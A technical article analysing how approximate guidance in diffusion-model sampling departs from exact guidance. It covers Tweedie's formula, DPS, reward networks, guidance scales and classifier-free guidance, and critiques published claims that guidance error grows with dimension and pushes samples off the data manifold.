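# Inexact guidance in diffusion sampling: how samples leave the data manifold and what that does to reliability

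## Diffusion sampling, guidance and the data manifold

Diffusion models generate an image, a molecule or a planned route by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Without guidance, their samples resemble the training data. Most users want something narrower, such as a picture of one breed of dog or a route that earns a high reward. Guidance steers sampling toward such results by adjusting every denoising step along the gradient of a classifier, a reward model or a loss (the guide). The adjustment used in practice almost always differs from the one that probability theory prescribes, and several research groups think this difference causes samples to stop resembling the data.

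Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, tested Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates a whole route at once, in simulated two-dimensional mazes. They gave it a start and a goal, drew batches of routes, and used an oracle to detect wall crossings. Some routes, especially in the larger maze, began and ended in the right places but ran straight through a wall, so no agent could follow them.

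Lee and Choi name inaccurate guidance as the primary cause of failures like this one. They say it carries the half-denoised sample away from the region where real data lie. This explanation combines three claims that need separate evidence, namely that the guidance in use differs from the correct guidance, that the difference grows with the number of dimensions, and that the difference moves samples away from the data. The maze test cannot settle the third claim. The planner there had only a start and a goal to satisfy and no reward guide, so a faulty reward gradient can't explain the wall crossing. The question is therefore when inexact guidance pushes samples off the data, how far, and how that affects anyone who relies on the output.

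Concern about samples leaving the data manifold began earlier in image research. In *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, Chung, Sim and colleagues (2022) studied inpainting, or filling in a missing part of an image, and traced visible seams around the filled region to correction steps that push the sample off the manifold. In *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) described a similar problem in images guided by a loss function, and added that users keep their guidance steps small to avoid this, which slows sampling. According to *Denoising as Projection* (2026), the standard solvers for reconstructing images from measurements still generally do not guarantee that samples stay on the manifold.

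### Adding noise and removing it

A clean sample x_0 is a list of d numbers. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, d = 196,608. For a plan, d is the number of time steps multiplied by how many numbers describe the state and action at each step.

The forward process destroys x_0 gradually. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard, step t shrinks the sample by the factor √(1−β_t) and adds Gaussian noise of variance β_t. The steps compose, so one formula jumps from the clean sample to any noise level:

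x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1−α_t) ε

Here ε is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and α_t is the product of all the factors (1−β_s) up to step t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, which leaves α_t at about 0.00004 at the end, so that almost nothing of x_0 survives. (They write this product with a bar over the α and keep the plain letter for a single step. Most of the later papers drop the bar.)

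Reversing the process requires the score, ∇ log p(x_t), where p(x_t) is the density of noisy data at level t. The score points in the direction in which noisy data become denser fastest. If the sampler knew which x_0 lay behind a given x_t, the calculation would be trivial: x_t would have a Gaussian density centred on √α_t x_0, and the gradient of its logarithm would be −ε/√(1−α_t). The sampler does not know x_0. The true score is the average of that expression over every clean sample that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability. A network that predicts the average noise therefore supplies the score as well. Ho and colleagues train such a network, ε_θ, by adding known noise to training data and penalising the squared error of its prediction:

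∇ log p(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1−α_t)

The same averaging, solved for x_0 instead of for the noise, gives Tweedie's formula:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1−α_t) ∇ log p(x_t)) / √α_t

The left-hand side is the denoised estimate, the mean of the clean samples compatible with x_t. Computing it takes only one evaluation of the network, which is why so many guidance methods build on it. But because it is a mean, it may not look like any single sample. Early in sampling, when x_t is nearly all noise, very many different clean images could have produced it, and the estimate averages them. Ho and colleagues tracked the estimate during sampling and saw large-scale features appear first and details last.

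A reverse step moves the sample a little way up the score and adds back a small amount of fresh noise z:

x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t ∇ log p(x_t)) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t z

Ho and colleagues fix the variance σ_t² in advance, and found that setting it to β_t worked about as well as the alternative they tried. Each sampling step treats the distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t as Gaussian. This approximation is good only when β_t is small, which is why sampling takes so many steps.

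### Steering the sampler

Suppose the user wants samples of class y. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | y) is p(x_t) p(y | x_t) divided by p(y). The divisor does not depend on x_t, so it vanishes when one takes the logarithm and then the gradient:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term is the score the diffusion model already estimates. The second is the gradient of a classifier that takes noisy images as input. Classifier guidance adds this gradient to the score at every sampling step and doesn't require retraining the diffusion model.

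Rewards fit the same scheme. Let J(x_0) be the reward of a clean sample. The usual aim is to draw from the data distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

p_J(x_0) = p(x_0) exp J(x_0) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Choosing J(x_0) = log p(y | x_0) recovers the class label. In an inverse problem, where someone wants to recover an image from a blurred or incomplete measurement, J is minus the squared mismatch between the measurement and what x_0 would have produced, divided by twice the variance of the measurement noise. Janati, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods*, survey the methods for such problems and put them all in this form, with exp J in the role of the likelihood.

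To guide the sampler, replace the score in the reverse step by the score plus the guidance. The noise stays as it was and the mean shifts by the guidance times β_t/√(1−β_t). Practical code usually writes the step as

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + ω σ_t² g + σ_t z

where μ(x_t) is the mean of the unguided step, g is the gradient of the guide and ω is the guidance scale. With σ_t² = β_t and ω = 1 this matches the shift above to within about one percent on Ho and colleagues' noise schedule. Implementations differ in where they evaluate g. Diffuser takes the gradient at μ(x_t), a slightly less noisy point than x_t itself.

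Users often set ω above 1 because the samples then match the request more closely. Multiplying a classifier's gradient by ω is the same as raising p(y | x_t) to the power ω, which sharpens it. In general, however, the resulting samples do not follow the sharpened target p(x_0) p(y | x_0)^ω. The correct guidance for that target depends on the average of p(y | x_0)^ω over possible clean samples, whereas the scaled gradient uses the average of p(y | x_0), raised to the power ω. The two agree at ω = 1 but generally differ at other values, so a large guidance scale makes guidance inexact even with a perfect classifier.

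### The exact guidance term

What should g be, for an arbitrary reward? Take the target p_J, add noise to it with the forward process, and look at the density that results at level t. Writing q(x_t | x_0) for the Gaussian density of the forward process:

p_J(x_t) = (1/Z) ∫ q(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) exp J(x_0) dx_0

= (1/Z) p(x_t) ∫ p(x_0 | x_t) exp J(x_0) dx_0

= (1/Z) p(x_t) E[exp J(x_0) | x_t]

∇ log p_J(x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp J(x_0) | x_t]

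The second line uses Bayes' rule to replace q(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) with p(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t). The last line takes the logarithm and then the gradient, which removes Z. The final term is the exact guidance. Lee and Choi give the same derivation, taken from earlier work by Lu and colleagues, but their equation for the guided score has a minus sign before the guidance. The sign must be a plus, because a minus would drive samples towards low rewards. Lee and Choi's own sampling rule adds the gradient, as do Janati and colleagues in their version of the equation.

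Subtracting Tweedie's formula for p from the same formula for p_J shows that the exact guidance term equals √α_t/(1−α_t) times the difference between two denoised estimates. The first is the mean of the clean samples compatible with x_t after reweighting by exp J, and the second is their ordinary mean. Exact guidance therefore shifts the model's denoised estimate from the ordinary mean to one that gives more weight to high-reward samples.

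Exact guidance cannot produce samples outside the support of the data distribution. The target p_J contains the factor p(x_0), so wherever p(x_0) is zero, p_J is also zero for any finite reward. If no training route crosses a wall, a sampler with a perfect score, exact guidance and sufficiently small steps produces no route that crosses one. A wall crossing therefore proves that something in the sampler is inexact, but the error could come from the score network, the step size or the guidance.

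The expectation is usually impossible to compute. It averages over the distribution of clean samples that could lie behind x_t, and the model gives only that distribution's mean. Sampling from the distribution exactly would take a full run of the reverse process for each candidate, at every step. Janati and colleagues call this integral generally intractable and identify it as the main computational bottleneck in this kind of sampling. Practitioners therefore use substitutes for the exact expectation.

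Some methods train the guide on labelled samples with noise added at every level, using a network that takes x_t as input. A perfectly trained classifier gives exact guidance, because p(y | x_t) is the average of p(y | x_0) over the clean samples that could have produced x_t. Diffuser uses a network that predicts the reward by least squares, and such a network gives inexact guidance even when perfectly trained.

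Training-free guidance skips that work by taking a guide already built for clean data, evaluating it at the denoised estimate, and differentiating the result with respect to x_t. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the standard example, replaces the exact formula's mean over rewards with the reward of the mean.

In classifier-free guidance, developers train the diffusion network itself on pairs of samples and conditions, so it learns a conditional score directly and needs no separate guide. This requires paired data and a new round of training. The other methods' errors come from approximating E[exp J(x_0) | x_t], while errors in classifier-free guidance take a different form.

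### The data manifold and its noisy shells

Real data occupy a very small part of the space of possible values. For example, choosing all 196,608 values of an image at random almost certainly produces static. Theorists model this by assuming that the data lie on or near a data manifold, a set whose dimension k is much smaller than the dimension d of the full space. A step from a point on the manifold splits into a tangent component, which runs along the manifold toward other plausible samples, and a normal component, which points directly away from the manifold.

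Noisy samples are not on the data manifold, and should not be. Their correct location follows from how Gaussian noise behaves in many dimensions. The squares of d independent standard normal numbers add up to about d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The length of ε is therefore close to √d, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7 however large d becomes. The length is about 10 ± 0.7 for d = 100 and about 443 ± 0.7 for the colour image. High-dimensional noise therefore varies very little in length relative to its size, so Yang and colleagues treat it as spread evenly over a sphere.

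Chung and colleagues apply this to noisy data, on the assumption that the manifold is flat. Turn the coordinates so that the manifold fills the first k of them and the other d−k are zero. In those other coordinates the clean sample contributes nothing, and x_t is pure noise of variance 1−α_t. The distance from x_t to the scaled manifold √α_t M (the data manifold M with every point multiplied by √α_t) is the length of that noise:

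distance ≈ √((1−α_t)(d−k))

For d = 100, k = 5 and α_t = 0.5, this is √47.5, or about 6.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The tail bound in Chung and colleagues' proof guarantees that at least 98 percent of noisy samples lie between 5.1 and 8.6 from the scaled manifold. This thin region is the noisy shell for level t. Sampling moves from one shell to the next, and the distance shrinks as α_t rises until the last shell reaches the data manifold. A sample can miss its shell by being too close to the scaled manifold or too far from it.

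The surface at the centre of the shell has dimension d−1, as Chung and colleagues state, because fixing the distance imposes one equation on d coordinates. Yang and colleagues and Lee and Choi both cite that result but misprint the dimension as d−k. In the example, the correct dimension is 99, made up of five tangent directions and a 94-dimensional sphere in the remaining coordinates, whereas d−k would give 95. The error doesn't affect the formula for the distance, but it understates how freely a point can move within the shell. At any point on the shell, only one direction out of a hundred changes the distance to first order.

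The score also has a simple form in this flat setting if, as Chung and colleagues assume, the data are spread uniformly over the manifold, at least locally. The score at x_t is then minus the normal part of x_t, divided by 1−α_t, with no tangent part, and the denoised estimate is the point on the manifold nearest to the rescaled x_t. The score moves the sample back towards the data, while guidance selects among data points, which requires only a tangent component. Exact guidance on a flat manifold has no normal component, because it is proportional to the difference between two averages of points on the manifold, and both averages lie on it.

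Guidance can push a sample off its shell if it has a component normal to the shell. Chung and colleagues add that the network's score may be unreliable away from the shells, because the network was trained only on noisy data, nearly all of it close to them. The score may therefore be poor at directing a stray sample back. They infer this from the geometry rather than measuring it.

Real data manifolds are curved, and data is denser in some parts of them than in others. This uneven density gives the score a component tangent to the manifold. Curvature is a bigger problem, because the average of points on a curved set generally lies off the set. For example, the mean of all the points on a circle is its centre. Similarly, averaging two valid routes through a maze, one passing a wall on the left and the other on the right, can produce a route that goes through the wall.

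## How approximate guidance differs from exact guidance

Exact guidance averages exp J over the posterior, the distribution of clean samples that could have produced the noisy sample x_t. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that earlier samplers guided by a reward or energy function were all inexact.

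The usual methods depart from the exact term in four ways. A reward network trained by squared error estimates the average of J, while the exact term uses the average of exp J. DPS takes the reward of the average sample instead of averaging the rewards. Developers train classifiers to predict accurate probabilities, but guidance uses the classifiers' gradients. A guidance scale multiplies the gradient, but it should multiply the reward inside the average. More data and a larger network would remove only the classifier error.

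### The guidance terms in a common form

The terms are easier to compare as shifts of the denoised estimate, derived here from the definitions.

Start with how the posterior changes when x_t moves. Bayes' rule makes p(x_0 | x_t) equal to q(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) / p(x_t), and p(x_0) does not depend on x_t. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x_t leaves

∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = ∇ log q(x_t | x_0) − ∇ log p(x_t)

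The forward density q is Gaussian with mean √α_t x_0 and variance 1−α_t, and Tweedie's formula, rearranged, supplies the score:

∇ log q(x_t | x_0) = (√α_t x_0 − x_t) / (1−α_t)

∇ log p(x_t) = (√α_t E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t) / (1−α_t)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x_t:

∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = √α_t/(1−α_t) · (x_0 − E[x_0 | x_t])

Now let f be any function of the clean sample. Its posterior mean changes with x_t only because the posterior does, so

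∇ E[f(x_0) | x_t] = ∫ f(x_0) ∇p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0

= E[f(x_0) ∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) | x_t]

= √α_t/(1−α_t) · E[f(x_0) (x_0 − E[x_0 | x_t]) | x_t]

= √α_t/(1−α_t) · Cov(f(x_0), x_0 | x_t)

The second line uses ∇p = p ∇ log p. The covariance in the last line is a list of d numbers, one for each coordinate of x_0.

Choosing f = J gives the guidance from a perfectly trained squared-error network:

∇ E[J | x_t] = √α_t/(1−α_t) · Cov(J(x_0), x_0 | x_t)

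Choosing f = exp J and dividing by E[exp J | x_t], as the derivative of a logarithm requires, gives exact guidance:

∇ log E[exp J | x_t] = √α_t/(1−α_t) · ( E[x_0 exp J | x_t] / E[exp J | x_t] − E[x_0 | x_t] )

The bracketed term is the shift from the ordinary posterior mean to the reward-weighted posterior mean, which agrees with the result from Tweedie's formula in the previous section.

DPS needs the derivative of the denoised estimate itself. Letting f be each coordinate of x_0 in turn shows that this derivative is the matrix √α_t/(1−α_t) · Σ, where Σ is the posterior covariance of x_0. Janati and colleagues state this relation, and so do Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*. By the chain rule, DPS guidance is

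∇ J(E[x_0 | x_t]) = √α_t/(1−α_t) · Σ ∇J

with the ∇J on the right taken at the denoised estimate, as a gradient with respect to the clean sample.

The three shifts differ, but the factor in front of them is the same and depends only on the noise level. The exact shift is the difference between two averages over the same set of clean samples, so it can't be longer than the distance between the two samples farthest apart in that set. The other two shifts have no such limit, and they double if the user doubles J.

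### Reward networks trained by squared error

Diffuser trains its reward network by least squares on noisy plans, so the network can at best learn E[J | x_t]. Exact guidance differentiates log E[exp J | x_t] instead. Lee and Choi note that, by Jensen's inequality, E[J | x_t] is at or below this quantity, so even a perfectly trained network underestimates it.

It is tempting to conclude that the guidance is too weak. But the sampler uses only the gradient, and an underestimate of the same size everywhere has no effect on it. What matters is how the underestimate varies with x_t. When the reward varies little across the posterior,

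log E[exp J | x_t] ≈ E[J | x_t] + ½ Var(J | x_t)

so the guidance error is roughly ½ ∇Var(J | x_t). Exact guidance contains an extra pull towards noisy samples whose eventual reward is uncertain, because the exponential gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones. Squared-error guidance lacks that pull.

A planner with an all-or-nothing reward shows that the error can go either way. Suppose a route earns 10 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the probability, given x_t, that the finished route gets there. Then

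squared-error guidance = 10 ∇h

exact guidance = (e¹⁰ − 1) ∇h / (1 + h(e¹⁰ − 1))

Unless h is tiny, the exact expression is close to ∇h/h. When h, the chance of success, is 1 percent, exact guidance is about 100 ∇h and the squared-error version is ten times too weak. The two agree almost perfectly at 10 percent, and the squared-error version is nine times too strong at 90 percent. Both always point the same way in this case, so only the length is wrong, but no constant multiplier corrects it for every h.

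If the network were trained on exp J instead, it would learn the correct average under squared error, and the sampler could differentiate the logarithm of its output. But the exponential turns moderate differences in reward into enormous differences in training target, which can make training numerically unstable. Lu and colleagues warn of this instability for the exponential weights in their own training method.

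### Evaluating the reward at the denoised estimate

*One Step Further with Monte-Carlo Sampler to Guide Diffusion Better* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two approximations in DPS. DPS moves the expectation inside the reward, then uses the network's output in place of the true posterior mean. A perfect diffusion network would remove only the second approximation.

Ren and colleagues bound the first by a Jensen gap, the difference between E[J | x_t] and J(E[x_0 | x_t]). On average, this gap is at most half the trace of Σ times a constant that limits how fast the gradient of J can change. The trace, which is the sum of the coordinates' posterior variances, is large early in sampling and shrinks as the noise falls.

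However, they measure the gap against E[J | x_t], which is what a network trained with squared error learns. Closing the gap completely would turn DPS into squared-error guidance, with all the faults described in the previous section. The gap is also a difference in values, which can be large even when the gradients agree.

DPS does worse than a trained network on the all-or-nothing reward. The reward is 10 for success and 0 otherwise, so its gradient at the denoised estimate is zero almost everywhere and the sampler receives no guidance.

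For a linear reward J = a·x_0, the mean of the reward equals the reward at the mean, so both approximations give the same shift, Σa, but this can differ from the exact shift. Suppose a one-dimensional posterior has two equally likely values, −1 and +1, and the reward is J = 5x_0. The reward-weighted mean is tanh 5, or about 0.9999, so exact guidance shifts the denoised estimate from 0 almost to +1. The variance is 1, so both approximations shift the estimate to 5, which is five times as far from the centre as either possible value.

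### A Gaussian example

The comparison can be made explicit if the posterior is Gaussian with mean m (the denoised estimate) and covariance s²I, so that the coordinates are independent and each has standard deviation s. If s does not change with x_t, converting gradients with respect to m into gradients with respect to x_t multiplies them all by √α_t s²/(1−α_t). Their ratios stay the same, so we can compare the gradients with respect to m.

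For a linear reward a·x_0, the posterior mean of the reward is a·m, and so is the reward at the mean. The exact quantity is

log E[exp(a·x_0)] = a·m + ½ s²‖a‖²

The last term is the Jensen gap. It grows with the length of a but doesn't depend on m, so the gradient is a in every case. Exact and approximate guidance are therefore the same here in every dimension, however large the Jensen gap is.

Now let the reward be J = −‖x_0 − y‖²/(2σ²), as when someone has measured y with noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging J over the posterior gives

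E[J] = −(‖m − y‖² + d s²)/(2σ²)

This differs from J(m) only by a constant, so squared-error guidance and DPS agree:

approximate guidance = (y − m)/σ²

For the exact term, the integral of exp J against the posterior multiplies two Gaussians and integrates out x_0. The variances add, so the result is proportional to exp(−‖y − m‖²/(2(σ² + s²))), and

exact guidance = (y − m)/(σ² + s²)

The approximations ignore the uncertainty about x_0. They use the denoised estimate as if it were the clean sample, so they give any mismatch with y far too much weight. The overshoot factor is 1 + s²/σ². The numbers below are for σ = 0.1, with every coordinate of y − m equal to 0.5.

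| s | Exact guidance | Approximate guidance | Overshoot | Length of error, d = 100 | Length of error, d = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.85 (y − m) | 100 (y − m) | 26 times | 481 | 962 |
| 0.2 | 20 (y − m) | 100 (y − m) | 5 times | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 50 (y − m) | 100 (y − m) | 2 times | 250 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 80 (y − m) | 100 (y − m) | 1.25 times | 100 | 200 |

At s = 0.5, exact guidance moves the denoised estimate 96 percent of the way from m to y, while the approximations would move it 25 times the full distance. At s = 0.05, exact guidance moves it 20 percent of the way and the approximations 25 percent, a difference that would be hard to notice.

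Lee and Choi's inequality also holds in this case, but the guidance is still too strong. The squared-error network underestimates the value by more the farther m lies from y, so its slope towards y is too steep. Ren and colleagues' Jensen gap does not indicate the size of the error either. At s = 0.5 and d = 100, the gap is 1,250, although the gradients of E[J] and J(m) are identical and both are 26 times too long.

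When d goes from 100 to 400, the error doubles, but exact guidance also doubles, from about 19 to 38, and the overshoot stays at 26. The error grows because each added coordinate is wrong by the same amount, so the doubling does not by itself show that guidance gets worse in high dimensions. If the total distance ‖y − m‖ had stayed fixed as d grew, the error would not have grown. Any formal lower bound that rises with d must therefore assume something about how the reward and the data change with d.

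Real posteriors are rarely Gaussian. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that a Gaussian approximation can fail badly for images, because in high dimensions nearly all of its samples lie in a thin spherical shell around the mean, which may not touch the set of plausible images. The example therefore shows how the error arises and its direction for this reward, but the factor of 26 is not a prediction for an image model.

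### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier trained on noisy samples has no averaging error to correct, but its training loss is a weakness. Cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities. Both terms depend only on the probabilities at each noisy sample, not on their gradients.

Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes. If a classifier's log-probability has a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats many times over a short distance, its accuracy barely changes, but its gradient can vary wildly. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, use such ripples to build classifiers whose cross-entropy approaches the optimum while their guidance error does not shrink. They also cite experiments in which classifiers predicted the right label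 but had gradients that pointed the wrong way, which produced oversaturated or incoherent images. Unlike the Gaussian overshoot, this gradient error has no preferred direction.

Noise in the training data helps limit how steep the loss can be. Shen and colleagues model this effect by averaging a loss over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_t. If the loss never exceeds C, the slope of the averaged loss is at most C√(2/π)/σ_t. For C = 1, this bound is about 0.9 at σ_t = 0.9 and about 80 at σ_t = 0.01, so noise limits the slope strongly early in sampling but very little by the end.

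Training-free guidance uses a classifier trained on clean images instead of one trained on noisy images. Shen and colleagues compared a noise-trained classifier with an off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps on each, with no diffusion model involved. The noise-trained classifier's gradients built up something that looked like the target bird, but the ResNet-50's did not. When they used the ResNet-50 to steer a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", the classifier's loss fell to a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird. A low guidance loss is therefore poor evidence that the sample is right. Computing the posterior average exactly would not fix this, because here J itself is a bad measure of what the user wants.

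### What a guidance scale does to the target

In Lu and colleagues' formula, the guidance scale ω is inside the average, as ∇ log E[exp(ωJ) | x_t], whereas practical code computes the gradient first and then multiplies it by ω.

For squared-error guidance and DPS, the order makes no difference because both are proportional to J. Increasing the scale makes the existing error worse without adding a new kind. In the Gaussian example, the overshoot relative to the sharpened target is 1 + ωs²/σ², so at s = 0.5, increasing the scale ω from 1 to 10 raises the overshoot from 26 to 251.

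Scaling guidance can cause a large error even when the guide is perfect. For the same quadratic reward J, multiplying the exact guidance by 10 gives 10(y − m)/(σ² + s²), whereas the correct guidance for 10J is 10(y − m)/(σ² + 10s²). The scaled guidance is about 9.7 times too strong at s = 0.5 and 2.8 times too strong at s = 0.05.

Users can also lower the scale to compensate for guidance that overshoots. A scale of 1/26 would make the approximate guidance in the table exact for the original reward at s = 0.5, but at s = 0.05 the scale would have to be 0.8. A constant scale that is correct early therefore makes the guidance far too weak later.

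Classifier-free guidance has the same problem. It extrapolates from the unconditional score past the conditional one, and its nominal target is p(x | y)^ω p(x)^(1−ω). *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the bias arises because combining the noisy densities does not give the same result as adding noise to the combined density.

A one-dimensional case shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose all the data have variance 1, the class has variance 0.25 around the same mean, and ω = 3. The sharpened target then has variance 1/(3/0.25 − 2/1) = 0.1. At α_t = 0.5, its noisy version should have variance 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55. But the noisy class has variance 0.625 and all the noisy data together have variance 1, so the guided score is that of a Gaussian with variance 1/(3/0.625 − 2/1), or about 0.36. The noise alone contributes a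 variance of 0.5, so no clean distribution, not even a single point, has a noisy version that narrow.

*Understanding Mode Collapse* also reports that Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) found that the standard random sampler and DDIM, a deterministic alternative, produce different distributions with the same guidance, and that neither is the sharpened target. *REPA-G* (2026) guides images towards chosen visual features, and its scaled guidance reaches the sharpened target only under extra assumptions.

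Earlier authors inferred the bias informally from the mismatch in scores. *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves it by following the sampler's dynamics in simple settings. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) describes that work, by Chidambaram and colleagues, as covering one-dimensional distributions with two components. As the scale rises, samples gather at the edge of the class. They can also land well outside the region where the target has any probability, but in this result that requires both a large enough scale and an error, even a small one, in the learned score.

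The published DPS algorithm rescales its gradient differently, dividing it by the current mismatch between the measurement and the denoised estimate to limit the size of the updates. Porteous and colleagues worked out the target this implies for the standard schedule of 1,000 steps. Its reward is minus the unsquared mismatch, multiplied by between 3,600 and 18,000 depending on the user's setting. This target no longer depends on the measurement's actual noise level and nearly requires a perfect fit. It also makes the last steps numerically unstable. The factor of 26 therefore applies to the plain DPS gradient and not directly to this implementation.

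### The bias of finished DPS samples

A guidance error at one step does not determine how wrong the finished samples will be, because later steps may undo it or add to it. Porteous and colleagues derive an exact formula for the total error when the score is perfect and the steps are infinitely small.

At each noise level, plain DPS follows the score of a density proportional to p(x_t) exp J(E[x_0 | x_t]). This density is correct at both ends of sampling. At full noise it is the Gaussian from which sampling starts, and with no noise left it is the target p_J, because the denoised estimate is then the sample itself. But for the samples to match the densities in between, DPS would have to duplicate some samples and remove others along the way. It does neither, so it finishes with too many samples in some regions and too few in others.

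The formula measures this surplus by starting from a finished sample x and adding noise back. In the notation used so far, with continuous time and α_t = e^(−2t),

p_DPS(x) / p_J(x) = E[ b(X_T) exp( ∫ c(t, X_t) dt ) | X_0 = x ]

c(t, x_t) = −‖g_DPS‖² − α_t/(1−α_t)² · tr(Σ H Σ) − d/dt log Z_t

Here X_t is the sample after time t of added noise, and the integral runs from 0 to T. The factor b corrects for the starting distribution and is close to 1 when T is large. In the second line, g_DPS is the DPS guidance vector, H is the matrix of second derivatives of J at the denoised estimate, and Z_t is the constant that normalises the density DPS follows. With exact guidance, c is zero everywhere. DPS produces too many samples where c is high along the noising paths.

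In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, H is zero, and Σ and g_DPS are the same at every point. So c doesn't vary between points either, and no region gains relative to another.

With a noisy linear measurement, c is highest where the denoised estimate already fits the measurement and falls as the mismatch grows. Porteous and colleagues simplify the formula for this case by assuming that the low-noise part of the path dominates. DPS then behaves as if the measurement were more precise than it is, with a precision of 1/σ² + 2K/σ⁴ instead of 1/σ², where K depends on how strongly the denoised estimate responds to changes in x_t along the measured directions. The finished samples show the same overshoot as the Gaussian example.

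A test of the formula used two-dimensional data drawn from two Gaussian clusters, centred 5.5 above and 5.5 below the horizontal axis. The measurement gave the vertical coordinate as 0, with noise of variance 2.5. The cluster sizes made the correct posterior split evenly between the clusters, and 100,000 exact draws divided 50.1 to 49.9 percent. DPS then ran for 1,000 steps with the exact score, the exact denoised estimate and its exact derivative, so errors in a trained network could not affect the result. Of 100,000 DPS samples, 99.07 percent fell in the upper cluster and 0.93 percent in the lower.

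The measurement pulls both clusters towards the axis. The upper cluster is more spread out vertically and moves farther, to about 3.4 above the axis, while the lower one stays about 4.9 below. DPS gives that difference too much weight, and it also places samples too close to the axis within each cluster. Solving the formula numerically predicted a split of 99.05 to 0.95 percent. The numerical solution had some error (a total that should have been 1 came out as 1.087), but its agreement with the DPS samples leaves little doubt about where the bias comes from.

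The experiment isolates inexact guidance better than the maze test did, and it shows a different kind of damage. DPS samples from the upper cluster are still plausible data, but DPS produces far too many of them. A test that checked only whether each sample resembled the data would miss most of the error. The experiment also could not have shown samples leaving a data manifold, because the two clusters spread over the whole plane.

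Fast sampling methods probably can't avoid some bias of this sort. Porteous and colleagues cite a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2024) that sampling from such posteriors is computationally intractable in the worst case, even when the score is known exactly.

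## Lower bounds on guidance error and what they prove

In the Gaussian example, the guidance error doubled when the dimension rose from 100 to 400, but for a linear reward it was zero in every dimension. So whether the error grows with dimension depends on the reward. Two papers nevertheless claim lower bounds that grow with dimension, and both use them to explain why samples leave the data manifold. Yang and colleagues bound the Jensen gap, which is an error in the value of the loss, but guidance uses its gradient. Lee and Choi address the gradient, but their proof fails and their claim is false as stated.

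Two other results are better supported. A classifier can predict probabilities almost perfectly and still give bad guidance, and for some data no fast algorithm can compute exact guidance.

Readers can repeat the counterexamples and numerical checks below using only the definitions given so far, except where the text credits a paper.

### A lower bound on the Jensen gap

Let L be the loss that guidance should reduce, so that J = −L, and let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of the posterior. Yang and colleagues assume that the posterior is Gaussian and that L is β-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction at least as fast as the parabola ½β‖x‖². Then

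E[L(x_0) | x_t] − L(m) ≥ ½ β tr Σ

The proof is short. Strong convexity gives

L(x_0) ≥ L(m) + ∇L(m)·(x_0 − m) + ½β‖x_0 − m‖²

Averaging over the posterior removes the middle term and turns the last into ½β tr Σ. This argument doesn't assume that the posterior is Gaussian, so the bound holds for any posterior with covariance Σ. The trace is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap grows linearly with dimension and is very large for images.

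The inequality is correct, but it doesn't bound the guidance error. In the Gaussian example with d = 100, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, β is 100 and tr Σ is 25, so the bound equals the Jensen gap of 1,250. But that gap is the same at every noisy sample, so its gradient is zero and it adds nothing to the guidance error.

A Jensen gap of zero is no more informative, because the guidance can still be wrong. Suppose J = x_1x_2 and the two coordinates are independent Gaussians under the posterior, each with standard deviation s = 0.5. The mean of the product is the product of the means, so the Jensen gap is zero everywhere. This reward is an exception to the remark by Ren and colleagues that the gap vanishes only for affine functions. But computing E[exp(x_1x_2)] shows that when the two means are equal, exact guidance is 1/(1 − s²), or 1.33, times as strong as the approximation.

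A lower bound on the gradient would require showing that the gap changes from place to place. If the gap were 1,250 at one noisy sample and at most 250 at another sample 20 units away, its slope would have to reach at least 50 somewhere between them. Yang and colleagues' inequality gives only the 1,250.

The bound also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is false for inpainting. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the loss in a linear inverse problem is usually quadratic. But a quadratic is strongly convex only if it curves in every direction, and an inpainting loss doesn't depend on the missing pixels. For inpainting, β is therefore zero, and so is the bound. If A is the matrix that turns an image into its measurement y and the loss is ‖y − Ax_0‖², the exact gap is tr(AΣAᵀ), which for inpainting is the summed posterior variance of the known pixels.

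They argue that local strong convexity is enough for other losses, because a Gaussian rarely produces samples far from its mean. But in high dimensions, nearly all samples are far from the mean. With s = 0.1 and the 196,608 coordinates of a colour image, a typical sample lies about 44 from the mean, so the loss would have to be strongly convex out to that distance.

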